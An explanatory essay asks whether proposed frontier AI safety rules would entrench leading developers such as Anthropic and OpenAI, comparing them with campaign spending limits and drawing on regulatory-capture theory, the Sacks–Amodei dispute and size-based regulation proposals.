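# Do AI Safety Rules Protect the Leading Developers? A Comparison with Campaign Spending Limits

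## Spending limits, AI safety rules and what it means to protect an incumbent

AI safety rules legally require the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems to test a model for dangerous abilities, let outsiders check the work, or wait before building the next model. In autumn 2026 the leading American developers asked for such rules, and their opponents replied that the rules would shut out rivals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued on the same day for shared limits on how far AI may outgrow human intelligence. David Sacks,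 who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, which means regulation that comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, and on this view startups cannot absorb them.

Opponents of campaign spending limits similarly argue that voters already know the sitting politician, while a rival has to spend money to become known, so a cap may hold back the person who needs the money most. In both disputes, an incumbent is whoever already holds the position, whether a sitting politician or a developer at the front of AI. A challenger is a candidate trying to take the politician's seat, and the AI equivalent is an entrant, a firm trying to reach the front. A head start is an advantage that a cap does not limit, such as a politician's name recognition or a developer's existing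 model, customers and data. Entrenchment occurs when a rule makes incumbents harder to displace than they would be without it.

Elections are useful for studying whether limits protect incumbents because several countries have capped campaign spending for decades and election results are public. No country has yet put a comparable cap on AI development.

### The tools of campaign finance law

Campaign finance law has four main tools, and by 1974 US federal law used all of them. A spending limit caps how much a candidate may spend on a campaign. A contribution limit caps how much one donor may give to a candidate, which under the 1974 rules was $1,000 per election for an individual. Public funding pays part of a candidate's costs from the treasury, as a lump sum or by matching private donations. Disclosure requires campaigns to report where their money comes from, without limiting the amounts.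 Political committees had to record the name and address of anyone who gave more than $10 and report the source of every contribution above $100 each quarter, according to the text of the court case about the law on Justia, a free law library.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that capping a candidate's spending violates the First Amendment because it restrains political speech too directly, but that capping contributions is an acceptable way to prevent corruption. American candidates therefore face contribution limits but generally no mandatory spending limits. Britain, France, Canada and Brazil all cap candidates' spending, and free-speech law there has not prevented it.

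Defenders of the law had said that spending limits would equalise the candidates' resources. *Buckley v. Valeo*, a case summary by the Federal Election Commission, records the Court's reply that a limit might instead "handicap a candidate who lacked substantial name recognition" before the campaign began. Critics of AI rules could use this remark about incumbents almost word for word. But it was a conjecture, and the ruling rested mainly on speech. The law's challengers also alleged that its contribution limits discriminated against non-incumbents, but the Court found no evidence of this.

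Later rulings have narrowed what the government may cap. In *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006) the Court struck down Vermont's mandatory spending limits. On 30 June 2026 it struck down limits on what parties spend in coordination with their candidates, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports. The majority thought that contribution limits, disclosure and the rules on earmarking (money that a donor gives to a party with one candidate in mind) were enough protection. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that a donor who may give a candidate only $7,000 directly could now give a party up to $500,000 toward that candidate's expenses, according to the law firm Rock Fusco & Connelly's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Law That Limits Coordinated Spending*.

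Kagan's objection applies to caps in general, because a cap's effect depends on what it leaves unrestricted. A developer limited by a cap on training could instead spend the money on better data, more staff, or more computing power when the model answers questions.

### Why a leading model is expensive before any rule applies

An AI model of the kind in dispute is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust repeatedly until the model's predictions fit its training data. Each multiplication or addition in this process is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make the model. The legal thresholds are based on this total. People often confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a machine runs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an otherwise careful comparison of AI laws from the think tank CSIS, contains this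 error.

Training a leading model takes roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If a high-end AI chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, a reasonable round number, one chip would need about 32,000 years to do that much computation, and a hundred thousand chips would need about 116 days. At a few tens of thousands of dollars each, that many chips would cost billions, not counting electricity, buildings, staff and failed training runs. Renting them would cost less than buying them but would still be very expensive.

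These costs are a barrier to entry, though not one that regulation creates. A barrier to entry is a cost or condition that keeps new firms out and that existing firms do not face to the same degree. An incumbent also has to pay for its next training run, but it can draw on sales, while an entrant has to persuade investors. Kahn (2026) notes in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue in August 2026, so it can pay for a good deal of computing out of sales. Amodei, Anthropic's chief, accepts the general point. Kahn reports him saying that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much compute to train and serve. Models that anyone can download are only a partial remedy, since their users still need compute to run them.

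A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. One threshold under discussion in autumn 2026 was 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models. On the same assumptions as before, reaching it would take a thousand chips running for 116 days, and the hardware would cost tens of millions of dollars. A well-funded startup could reach it without being a frontier developer, which is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability.

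### Matching AI rules to campaign rules

"AI safety rules" covers several different things, and only some of them work like a spending limit.

| AI rule | Closest campaign rule | What they share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace limit or compute cap | Spending limit | Holds down how much, or how fast, a competitor may invest |
| Audits and reports | Filing duties | Takes staff time and paperwork, whatever the size of the operation |
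| Licence | Ballot access | Without permission there is no contest |
| Compute threshold | Exemption for small campaigns | Frees small competitors from the duties |
| Public computing | Public funding | The state pays part of the cost of competing |

A pace limit is a rule or agreement that slows or caps the development of more capable models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes it as ensuring that companies take enough time to safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm the work, without halting training. A compute cap is the pace limit most like a spending limit, because both cap an input. A compulsory wait between models restricts timing instead, more like the laws in some countries that forbid campaigning before an official date.

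Limits on the pace of AI development differ from campaign spending limits in two ways, one that favours incumbents and one that can favour entrants. First, every candidate's spending returns to zero after an election, while an incumbent developer keeps its models, customers and data through any pause. Second, a spending limit usually binds the challenger as tightly as the sitting politician, but a legislature can write a pace limit that applies only above a certain level of capability. Such a rule would slow the incumbents and let an entrant catch up, at least until the entrant reached that level.

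Audit and reporting rules don't cap anything, and they resemble the quarterly filings that American campaigns have to make. CSIS found four duties that recur across US state laws and the EU's AI Act: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and reduce them. The worry for entrants is the fixed compliance cost, which does not shrink with the size of the firm. Sacks had this cost in mind on 30 November. The worry is reasonable, but the argument about name recognition doesn't support it, because that argument is about spending caps.

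A licence is government permission that a developer must have before it trains or releases a model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Amodei favours a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release. Election laws impose a similar requirement when they make candidates collect signatures or pay a deposit to get on the ballot. In *Buckley*, the challengers argued that the law's conditions for receiving public money were as burdensome as unconstitutional ballot-access laws, but the Court rejected the comparison because a candidate without the money could still run. Similarly, a developer that pays for an audit has less money but can still compete, whereas one that is refused a licence cannot.

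Thresholds decide whom the other rules reach. A person running for US federal office need not register with the FEC until the campaign has raised or spent more than $5,000. The state AI laws and the EU AI Act set thresholds by compute and, in some states, revenue. The effect of a threshold depends largely on where it is set and whether anyone updates it. In October 2026 Sacks complained that a draft bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cover much smaller startups, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Similarly, if a dollar exemption stays fixed, inflation brings smaller campaigns under the rules over time.

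Public computing is computing time that a government buys for researchers or firms that could not otherwise afford it. A programme that allocated it by past results would favour established researchers and firms, as public campaign funding can favour established parties. The American presidential system fully funded the major parties' general election campaigns but gave minor and new parties a share that depended on their votes. Candidates who took the money had to accept a spending limit, which the Court allowed because taking the money was voluntary.

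Contribution limits have no obvious counterpart in AI. The nearest would be a cap on how much one investor may put into one developer, which is not among the five principles for legislation in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Testing the comparison therefore requires evidence about spending limits. American elections provide plenty of data on contribution limits but very little on mandatory spending limits, so the evidence has to come mostly from other countries.

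The two kinds of rule also differ in purpose. Equalising the candidates was one of the declared aims of the American spending limits, so a limit that entrenched incumbents would have defeated that aim. Safety rules exist to prevent harm, so an audit requirement that entrenches the leading developers may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm.

### Four tests of entrenchment

Regulatory capture and entrenchment are easy to confuse. Capture concerns whose interests a rule comes to serve, and arguments about it tend to focus on motive. Entrenchment is an effect on competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and that this matters even if the concern about safety is genuine. It does matter for how much to trust the proposal, but motive doesn't determine whether a proposal locks out rivals.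 Finding that out requires checking four things about what happens to competitors.

1. How many newcomers enter? In AI this is the number of firms that start training models near the frontier. In elections it is the number of challengers who run.
2. Do the newcomers survive? A startup that trains one model and then sells itself to an incumbent has entered the market but has not lasted in it. The nearest equivalent in politics is a challenger who drops out before polling day, or never runs again.
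3. Does the ranking of the leaders change? In elections this mostly means that incumbents lose. In AI the identity of the firm that moves up matters as well. Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game, which is a real change at the top, but both companies were already there. It is evidence of rivalry between incumbents and tells an observer little about entrants.
4. How does the burden differ by size? Take an invented compliance cost of $10 million a year. For a company with revenue of $65 billion it comes to about 0.015 per cent. For a startup with a budget of $20 million it is half of everything.

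These tests can give conflicting results. An exemption for small developers might bring in many new firms that stop growing just below the threshold. The exemption would then do well on the test of entry but badly on the test of the leaders' ranking. A heavy burden on small firms is a reason to expect entrenchment, but it does not show that any firm stayed out because of it.

Each test also needs a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. Suppose nine in ten sitting politicians win re-election under a spending limit. To judge the limit's effect, we need to know how many would have won without it, since incumbents tend to do well under most systems. Likewise, a fall in the number of new AI developers after a safety law might come from the law or from the rising cost of training runs. Election researchers have thousands of contests to study, and can compare the same seats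 before and after a change or similar places with different limits. AI has only a handful of leading companies, which sell into a single world market. The governors of California and New York signed their frontier AI laws only in September and December 2025, so comparing the number of entrants before and after would mix the effect of those laws with everything else that happened to the industry in 2026.

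## The view that safety rules protect the leading developers

It will take years to learn the effects of the frontier AI laws by counting entrants. Many critics think they can already predict those effects from what regulation did in airlines, trucking and banking. The theory behind that prediction comes largely from George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971).

### What an industry wants from regulation

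In "The Theory of Economic Regulation", the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This contradicted a common view of his day, that governments regulate an industry to protect the public. The article is now almost synonymous with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase never appears in it.

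The argument starts from the government's power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry might want the government to use that power in four ways: to hand over tax money, keep out new firms, hold back substitute products, or fix prices. A subsidy attracts new firms, which then claim a share. Stigler used this to explain why American refiners got quotas on imported oil instead of cash. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, and $2.5 billion in cash would have served the refiners equally well if they had not had to split it with every new refinery.

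Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry, and gave examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line (a major long-distance carrier) since Congress created it in 1938. Trucking firms filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new federal licences, yet the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though the freight they hauled grew enormously. Some rules that restricted competitors looked like road safety or maintenance measures. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

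Stigler argued that voters put up with this because each of them loses too little to make finding out about it worthwhile. The industry has much to gain, and it can offer politicians votes and money. He conjectured that a concentrated industry can invest more in such a campaign because fewer firms can let others pay for it.

His statistical evidence was weaker than his examples. He predicted that American states would license an occupation earlier where it was larger and more urban. Across eleven occupations, all the statistically significant results fit this prediction, but more than half of the results were not significant, and he called them "not robust". His airline example has lasted better. Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), opens with the Civil Aeronautics Board's forty years without a new trunk carrier.

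### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory doesn't explain why people with no stake in an industry campaign for rules that protect it. The economist Bruce Yandle ran into this puzzle in 1976, when he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected companies to welcome his help against expensive rules, but some were afraid he would succeed.

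*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut. The two groups don't need to meet or like each other. Yandle thought such efforts succeed most often where there is a serious public concern, as there was with alcohol. Regulators prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, because these are easier to enforce and have "a false ring of fairness". Such rules can do the most damage to small firms, which pay the same as large ones.

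A good rule with sincere supporters can still harm competition. The economist Sam Peltzman makes this argument in a reassessment of Stigler, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes. The US requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective is costly, and large established firms manage it far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its costs drove many smaller banks out of business. Likewise, someone can accept that advanced AI models are dangerous and still expect safety rules to entrench the companies that build them.

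### The election version

In campaign finance, the regulated people write the rules. Members of Congress vote directly on the spending limits that will apply to their next challengers, whereas an airline had to win over the Civil Aeronautics Board.

Bradley Smith, a law professor who later chaired the Federal Election Commission, argued in *Faulty Assumptions and Undemocratic Consequences of Campaign Finance Reform* (1996) that spending limits protect the incumbent's head start in name recognition. He also objected to contribution limits, because an incumbent can collect many small cheques from past donors, whereas an unknown candidate may need a few large ones to get started. The critics' main empirical evidence was the political scientist Gary Jacobson's finding that spending helps challengers more than incumbents. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in part in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003),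 argued that even an equal limit on campaign speech favours incumbents.

Stigler had described nearly the same mechanism in finance. The Securities and Exchange Commission was about to gain the power to limit what mutual funds spend on selling to investors. He predicted that this would help large funds by slowing the growth of small ones and reducing what large funds needed to spend to stay ahead. A limit on how much companies may spend on training AI models could help an incumbent developer in both ways.

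### The charge against Anthropic and OpenAI

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, applied Yandle's theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his account, the bootleggers were AI chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a small cartel of suppliers and kept out startups and open-source competitors. Andreessen, too, cited Dodd-Frank as a precedent. Its supporters had wanted to deal with banks that were too big to fail, but those banks had since grown much bigger.

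The charge became a public quarrel between the White House and Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had argued in his essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that people should stop pretending AI cannot threaten humanity. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Axios' *New AI battle* reports. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

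The dispute was about state AI laws. The White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on them, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow innovation. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and then became the only major AI company to publicly support California's SB 53 before it passed. The bill requires AI developers to disclose safety information and protects whistleblowers. Clark answered that Anthropic would have preferred one federal standard, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help everyone. Sacks also has interests at stake, and Axios asked whether someone from the technology investment world can make this accusation without hypocrisy.

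Sacks broadened the argument during 2026. In an interview summarised in 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, he described the frontier as a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead in market share, revenue growth and capability, and he thought the two were using safety to bargain with the government. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and argued that the companies could simply slow down if they were worried. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted them to stop requesting a waiver from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would override product liability.

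Official approval can also help a developer defend itself against lawsuits, a benefit unrelated to new entrants. People harmed by a product can sue its maker under product liability law, and a company with official approval for its model can reply that the government judged it safe. Gregory Lyakhov makes this argument in The Patriot Post's *Why Are AI Companies Begging Washington to Regulate Them?* (2026), alongside the more usual one that OpenAI and Anthropic can afford a complicated federal system and a startup may not. He adds that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has asked whether new rules combined with special antitrust treatment would protect established companies from competition.

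Supporters of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, have a different complaint. Amodei argues that these models are harder to keep safe because the developer cannot later withdraw access or update the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the two companies, which are rivals for customers, were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models in July 2026. Critics including Sacks replied that extra scrutiny could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. This barrier might not be financial. If a rule required every developer to be able to switch off a released model, an open-weight developer could not comply however much it spent. Open-model advocates also fear measures against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Treating distillation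 as theft of intellectual property could in practice restrict open models whose developers had copied nothing.

Some critics who are neither investors nor on the political right also distrust the leading companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they still want safety talks with a proper structure. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Noah therefore treats the risk of capture as a reason to write different rules, while Sacks treats it mostly as a reason to have fewer.

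### Why AI may be easy to capture

Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), published in *AI & Society*, focuses on the structure of the industry rather than the motives of particular companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper that shares the concern about capture, cites Metcalf for three features that make high-technology industries prone to it: rapid innovation, information that companies have and regulators lack, and concentrated resources. Each plausibly makes regulators more dependent on companies. Officials' knowledge goes out of date quickly, so they have to keep asking the developers what has changed. They cannot easily check the answers, because the developers hold the models and the test results. And when a few companies have most of the money and staff, officials hear from the same few people.

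The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, combines this reasoning with Yandle's. Its Baptists are AI safety advocates, many of whom it considers "undoubtedly sincere". Their warnings make it easier for politicians to support rules that would otherwise look like favours to large companies. Companies can then use their technical knowledge to influence details such as the legal definition of a developer, which determines who pays to comply. They already have lobbyists and contacts, while entrepreneurs who have yet to start a company have no one to represent them. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers and a new interest group that becomes stronger as its industry grows. On that view, if policymakers wait for better evidence before regulating, the industry will be harder to resist.

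R Street and Sacks disagree, though, about how competitive the market is. R Street argues that intense competition gives the leading firms a strong motive to seek protection. It cites research finding that leadership has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and estimates that prices, adjusted for quality, have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Sacks describes a duopoly, which would leave fewer rivals for a rule to exclude. If R Street is right, entrants have been doing well and should do visibly worse once the rules take effect.

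### The argument in steps

The general case for entrenchment, without any claim about who is sincere, runs as follows.

1. **Part of the cost of compliance is fixed.** This needs a rule that asks roughly the same of a company with fifty employees as of one with five thousand. If the duties grow with the size of the developer, or small developers are exempt, the fixed part shrinks or disappears.

2. **Large companies spread the fixed cost over more revenue.** If the cost is F and revenue is R, the burden is F/R, which falls as R rises. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of this view, reports its advocates' claim that for startups living on venture funding the cost can be fatal. For that to be true, the rule has to reach companies while they are still small. The invented $10 million cost that would take half of a small startup's budget is only 1 per cent for an entrant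 that has raised $1 billion.

3. **Large companies have the lawyers and the regulator's ear.** They can therefore influence the details of a rule as well as pay for it. This needs regulators to rely on them for information, and no opposing group with similar access. Stigler himself noted a force in the other direction. Politics gives small firms more weight than the market does, and the first oil import quotas allowed the smallest refineries 11.4 per cent of their daily oil input against 3.8 per cent for the largest. That pattern was typical of industries with many firms, which frontier AI is not. Influence also falls short of capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who interviewed 17 AI policy experts, define capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare above public welfare, so the influence has to make the rule worse for the public.

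4. **The rule raises rivals' costs by more than it raises the incumbents' own.** Incumbents pay too, so they profit only if what they gain from weaker competition exceeds their own bill. The rule also has to cover the whole market. Stigler observed that an occupation cannot usefully regulate one part of an integrated market, because customers go elsewhere. An American rule that reached only American developers would burden American startups but might also send customers to Chinese models, so American incumbents would gain little unless foreign models had to meet the same standard.

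5. **Some entrants stay out or fail as a result.** Suppose a startup expects a profit of π after paying for chips, staff and everything else. Without the rule it enters if π is above zero, and with the rule it enters only if π is above F. The rule therefore excludes only startups whose π lies between zero and F. If the price of a training run has already put off everyone except firms that expect to earn billions, there may be nobody in that range.

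6. **The protection lasts.** This needs technology not to overtake the rule. Yandle gives the example of AT&T, whose telephone monopoly weakened when microwave, satellite and computer technology outgrew its wires. Regulation had by then become a nuisance to the company it protected, because it barred AT&T from the fields that its own inventions had helped to open. A safety rule built around the size of a training run could age in the same way if developers found cheaper routes to the same capability.

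## The views that regulation need not protect them

The argument that safety rules entrench the leading developers depends on the rules applying to new entrants and costing them about as much as they cost the leaders. Some supporters of regulation would avoid entrenchment by writing rules that cover only the largest developers. Others would apply existing law on dangerous products, collusion and consumer protection to AI companies instead of creating a regulator for them.

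### Regulating companies by size

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to companies rather than to models or uses. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier. A threshold this high exempts startups, which they think reduces the pressure regulation puts on a market to concentrate.

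Arithmetic supports these views. If complying costs F and the law covers only companies that spend more than T a year, compliance always takes up less than F/T of a covered company's spending. Using the invented compliance cost of $10 million again, the burden stays below 1 per cent if T is $1 billion. It could approach 10 per cent if T is $100 million, the training cost that would have brought a model under California's vetoed bill SB 1047.

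A compute threshold gives no such guarantee, because compute gets cheaper each year, which lets poorer companies reach the same number of FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly used less training compute than SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Both models do better with more computing time per question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Training compute is also hard to count, because lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the compute that produced artificial training data. If two states decided differently, the law could cover a model in one state but not the other.

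Laws about how AI is used spare the developer but can burden many more people. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators were considering until March 2025, would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, which by their own description the bill exempted, but a mid-sized employer would have faced the same problem. Such a law could help the leading developers indirectly, if customers who had to document every AI tool settled on one well-known supplier. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't make this argument; they worry that companies would adopt AI more slowly.

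Their main precedent is finance. American law regulates banks and insurers largely as firms, with duties that vary by size, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines one at a time, because a drug that has already shipped rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does. Critics of AI rules draw the opposite lesson from finance and blame the Dodd-Frank Act for driving smaller banks out of business. Both views can be right, because size-based duties protect small firms only if those firms actually escape them.

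A spending trigger can also catch an entrant before it has sold anything. Any company trying to match a leading model will soon plan to spend $1 billion a year, so a well-funded newcomer could fall under the law in its first year. A revenue trigger, such as the $500 million in California's SB 53, would spare it the heaviest duties until its revenue reached that level. How much this matters depends on the duties, which Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open. They describe a range from publishing safety information to oversight like that of nuclear power plants, with site licences and continuous inspections. Under nuclear-style oversight, F might deter even a company with a billion dollars.

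Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a larger problem, for which they admit they have no very good answer. If models well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, a law that covered only the biggest spenders would miss those models. This is a realistic possibility. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of American frontier models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A developer that efficient might stay below a spending threshold for years. Exempting small developers therefore reduces safety only slightly as long as dangerous models remain expensive to build. If they become cheap, a government has to choose between covering small developers, which brings back the barrier to entry, and leaving the danger unregulated.

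Ball has since asked for more than disclosure. In June 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, wrote in the New York Times that Congress should mandate audits by independent experts under government oversight. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile newsletter article, treats this request as "the whole game". But an audit rule shuts out entrants only if it applies to companies that cannot afford an audit, and the sentence Dossier quotes gives no minimum size for the developers it would cover.

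### Anthropic's replies to the capture charge

Anthropic's leaders have answered mainly by pointing to exemptions for smaller companies. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that SB 53 applied only to the largest companies and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption to protect startups. He added that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them are its customers.

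The point about customers is sound for most of "the startup ecosystem" that Sacks had accused Anthropic of damaging, because most startups build products on someone else's model. But an entrant that trains its own frontier model is a competitor, and Anthropic's interest in selling to startups gives it no reason to welcome it. For such entrants, the argument depends on the exemption.

Amodei made a broader reply in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". In a post on X, Amodei rejected the idea that people must choose between regulation that concentrates AI in a few hands and wide distribution without regulation. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. He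 said Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Besides the exemptions, he cited stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and a pace limit that would slow the best models without constraining developers who are catching up.

Amodei goes further than Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want regulation to avoid hurting entrants. He thinks it can improve entrants' position. He also says his proposals hurt the business interests of the frontier labs. Yet Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to his call for a slower pace, as Karpf notes, even though it would slow their own companies. They may share Amodei's fears, or expect to lose little if their closest rivals have to slow down too, or both. Either motive could explain their support, so it doesn't settle whether the rule would help an entrant.

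Jack Clark has said less about competition in his replies. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, he called the accusation of regulatory capture "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. That answers an accusation of disloyalty better than one of entrenchment. On a podcast in June 2026, the hosts asked whether the law should require an outside firm, similar to an auditor or a credit-rating agency, to sign off on new models. Clark replied that Anthropic had recently proposed something like that, according to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. He wanted a system "more subtle and technocratic" than the existing one.

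The exemptions in SB 53 were from a disclosure law, and Anthropic has since asked for heavier rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Amodei thought transparency laws were not enough and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of frontier models that failed safety tests. Losing a release costs a company far more than writing a safety report, so exemptions from this kind of rule have to be much better designed, particularly for entrants that have just outgrown them.

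Open-weight models are a hard case for the same reason. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a July 2026 letter urging Washington not to restrict such models, but Anthropic did not. Amodei answered that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". How reassuring that is depends on who decides which capabilities are dangerous, and on what evidence.

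### Competition under regulation, and without it

Jeremy Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, thinks Sacks poses a false choice between safety rules and competition. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to obey more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn accepts that the rules probably keep some restaurants from opening and are easier for large chains to follow, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He also says that the car industry is somewhat concentrated, but doubts that regulation is the main reason.

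Restaurants are a poor comparison for frontier AI. If a rule prevented one restaurant in ten from opening, diners would still have thousands of others, but keeping two developers out of a field of six or seven would change the market. The car industry is closer, since a new carmaker also has to spend heavily before it sells anything. Kahn offers no evidence on why car manufacturing is concentrated, but if he is right, a safety rule can be a minor cost in an industry that is already expensive to enter. Kahn also thinks food safety and product rules leave the public better off, which could be true even if the rules entrenched large firms.

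Sacks also objects that an approval agency would create long queues of models waiting for tests, and that it would handicap the United States because China would not accept the same constraints. Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than America on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Clark made a similar point in October 2026, contrasting Trump's opposition to regulation with China's attitude. But labelling content is a much lighter duty than delaying a model, so China's willingness to require labelling is weak evidence that it would require delays.

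Supporters of campaign spending limits argue that a contest without a cap already favours whoever has more money, often the incumbent. In an invented example, an incumbent can raise $3 million and a challenger $500,000. Without a limit, the incumbent can outspend the challenger six to one. A limit of $500,000 makes their spending equal. The incumbent is still better known, but can no longer use money to widen the lead.

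AI has the same problem on a larger scale, because the leading developers can put their revenue into the next training run. Sacks says frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", but Amodei thinks it tends to concentrate power with or without regulation. If Amodei is right, opposing every rule would not keep the field open. A disclosure law for large companies would not open it either, since the leaders could still outspend everyone. Only a limit on compute or pace could narrow the gap the way a spending limit does.

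A pace limit can restrain only the leaders, which campaign law mostly cannot do. Congress tried something similar in 2002, when it raised contribution limits for candidates whose opponents spent heavily from their own money, but the Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Davis v. FEC* (2008). Evidence that ordinary spending limits hurt challengers therefore would not count directly against a pace limit that exempts new entrants.

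### Ordinary law without a special regulator

The law professor Zephyr Teachout, writing in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), objects to the AI companies' requests for immunity from the law against collusion, a federal agency that would regulate only AI, and preemption, which means that federal law would override state law. She thinks all three would free the companies from rules that bind everyone else. She traces the habit of seeking such exemptions to Section 230, the federal provision that has shielded internet platforms from many ordinary lawsuits for thirty years. She also sees a financial motive, since "new regulatory regimes are far easier to control than old ones".

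Teachout's alternative relies on lawsuits and investors. If a product injures people, they and state attorneys general can sue its maker, so investors avoid products that carry high liability. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must also disclose serious risks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can stop the sale if it does not. Teachout expects investors to refuse to fund a company that admits its product might destroy civilisation, so the company would not build it. She credits lawsuits with making cars safer and with forcing drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed.

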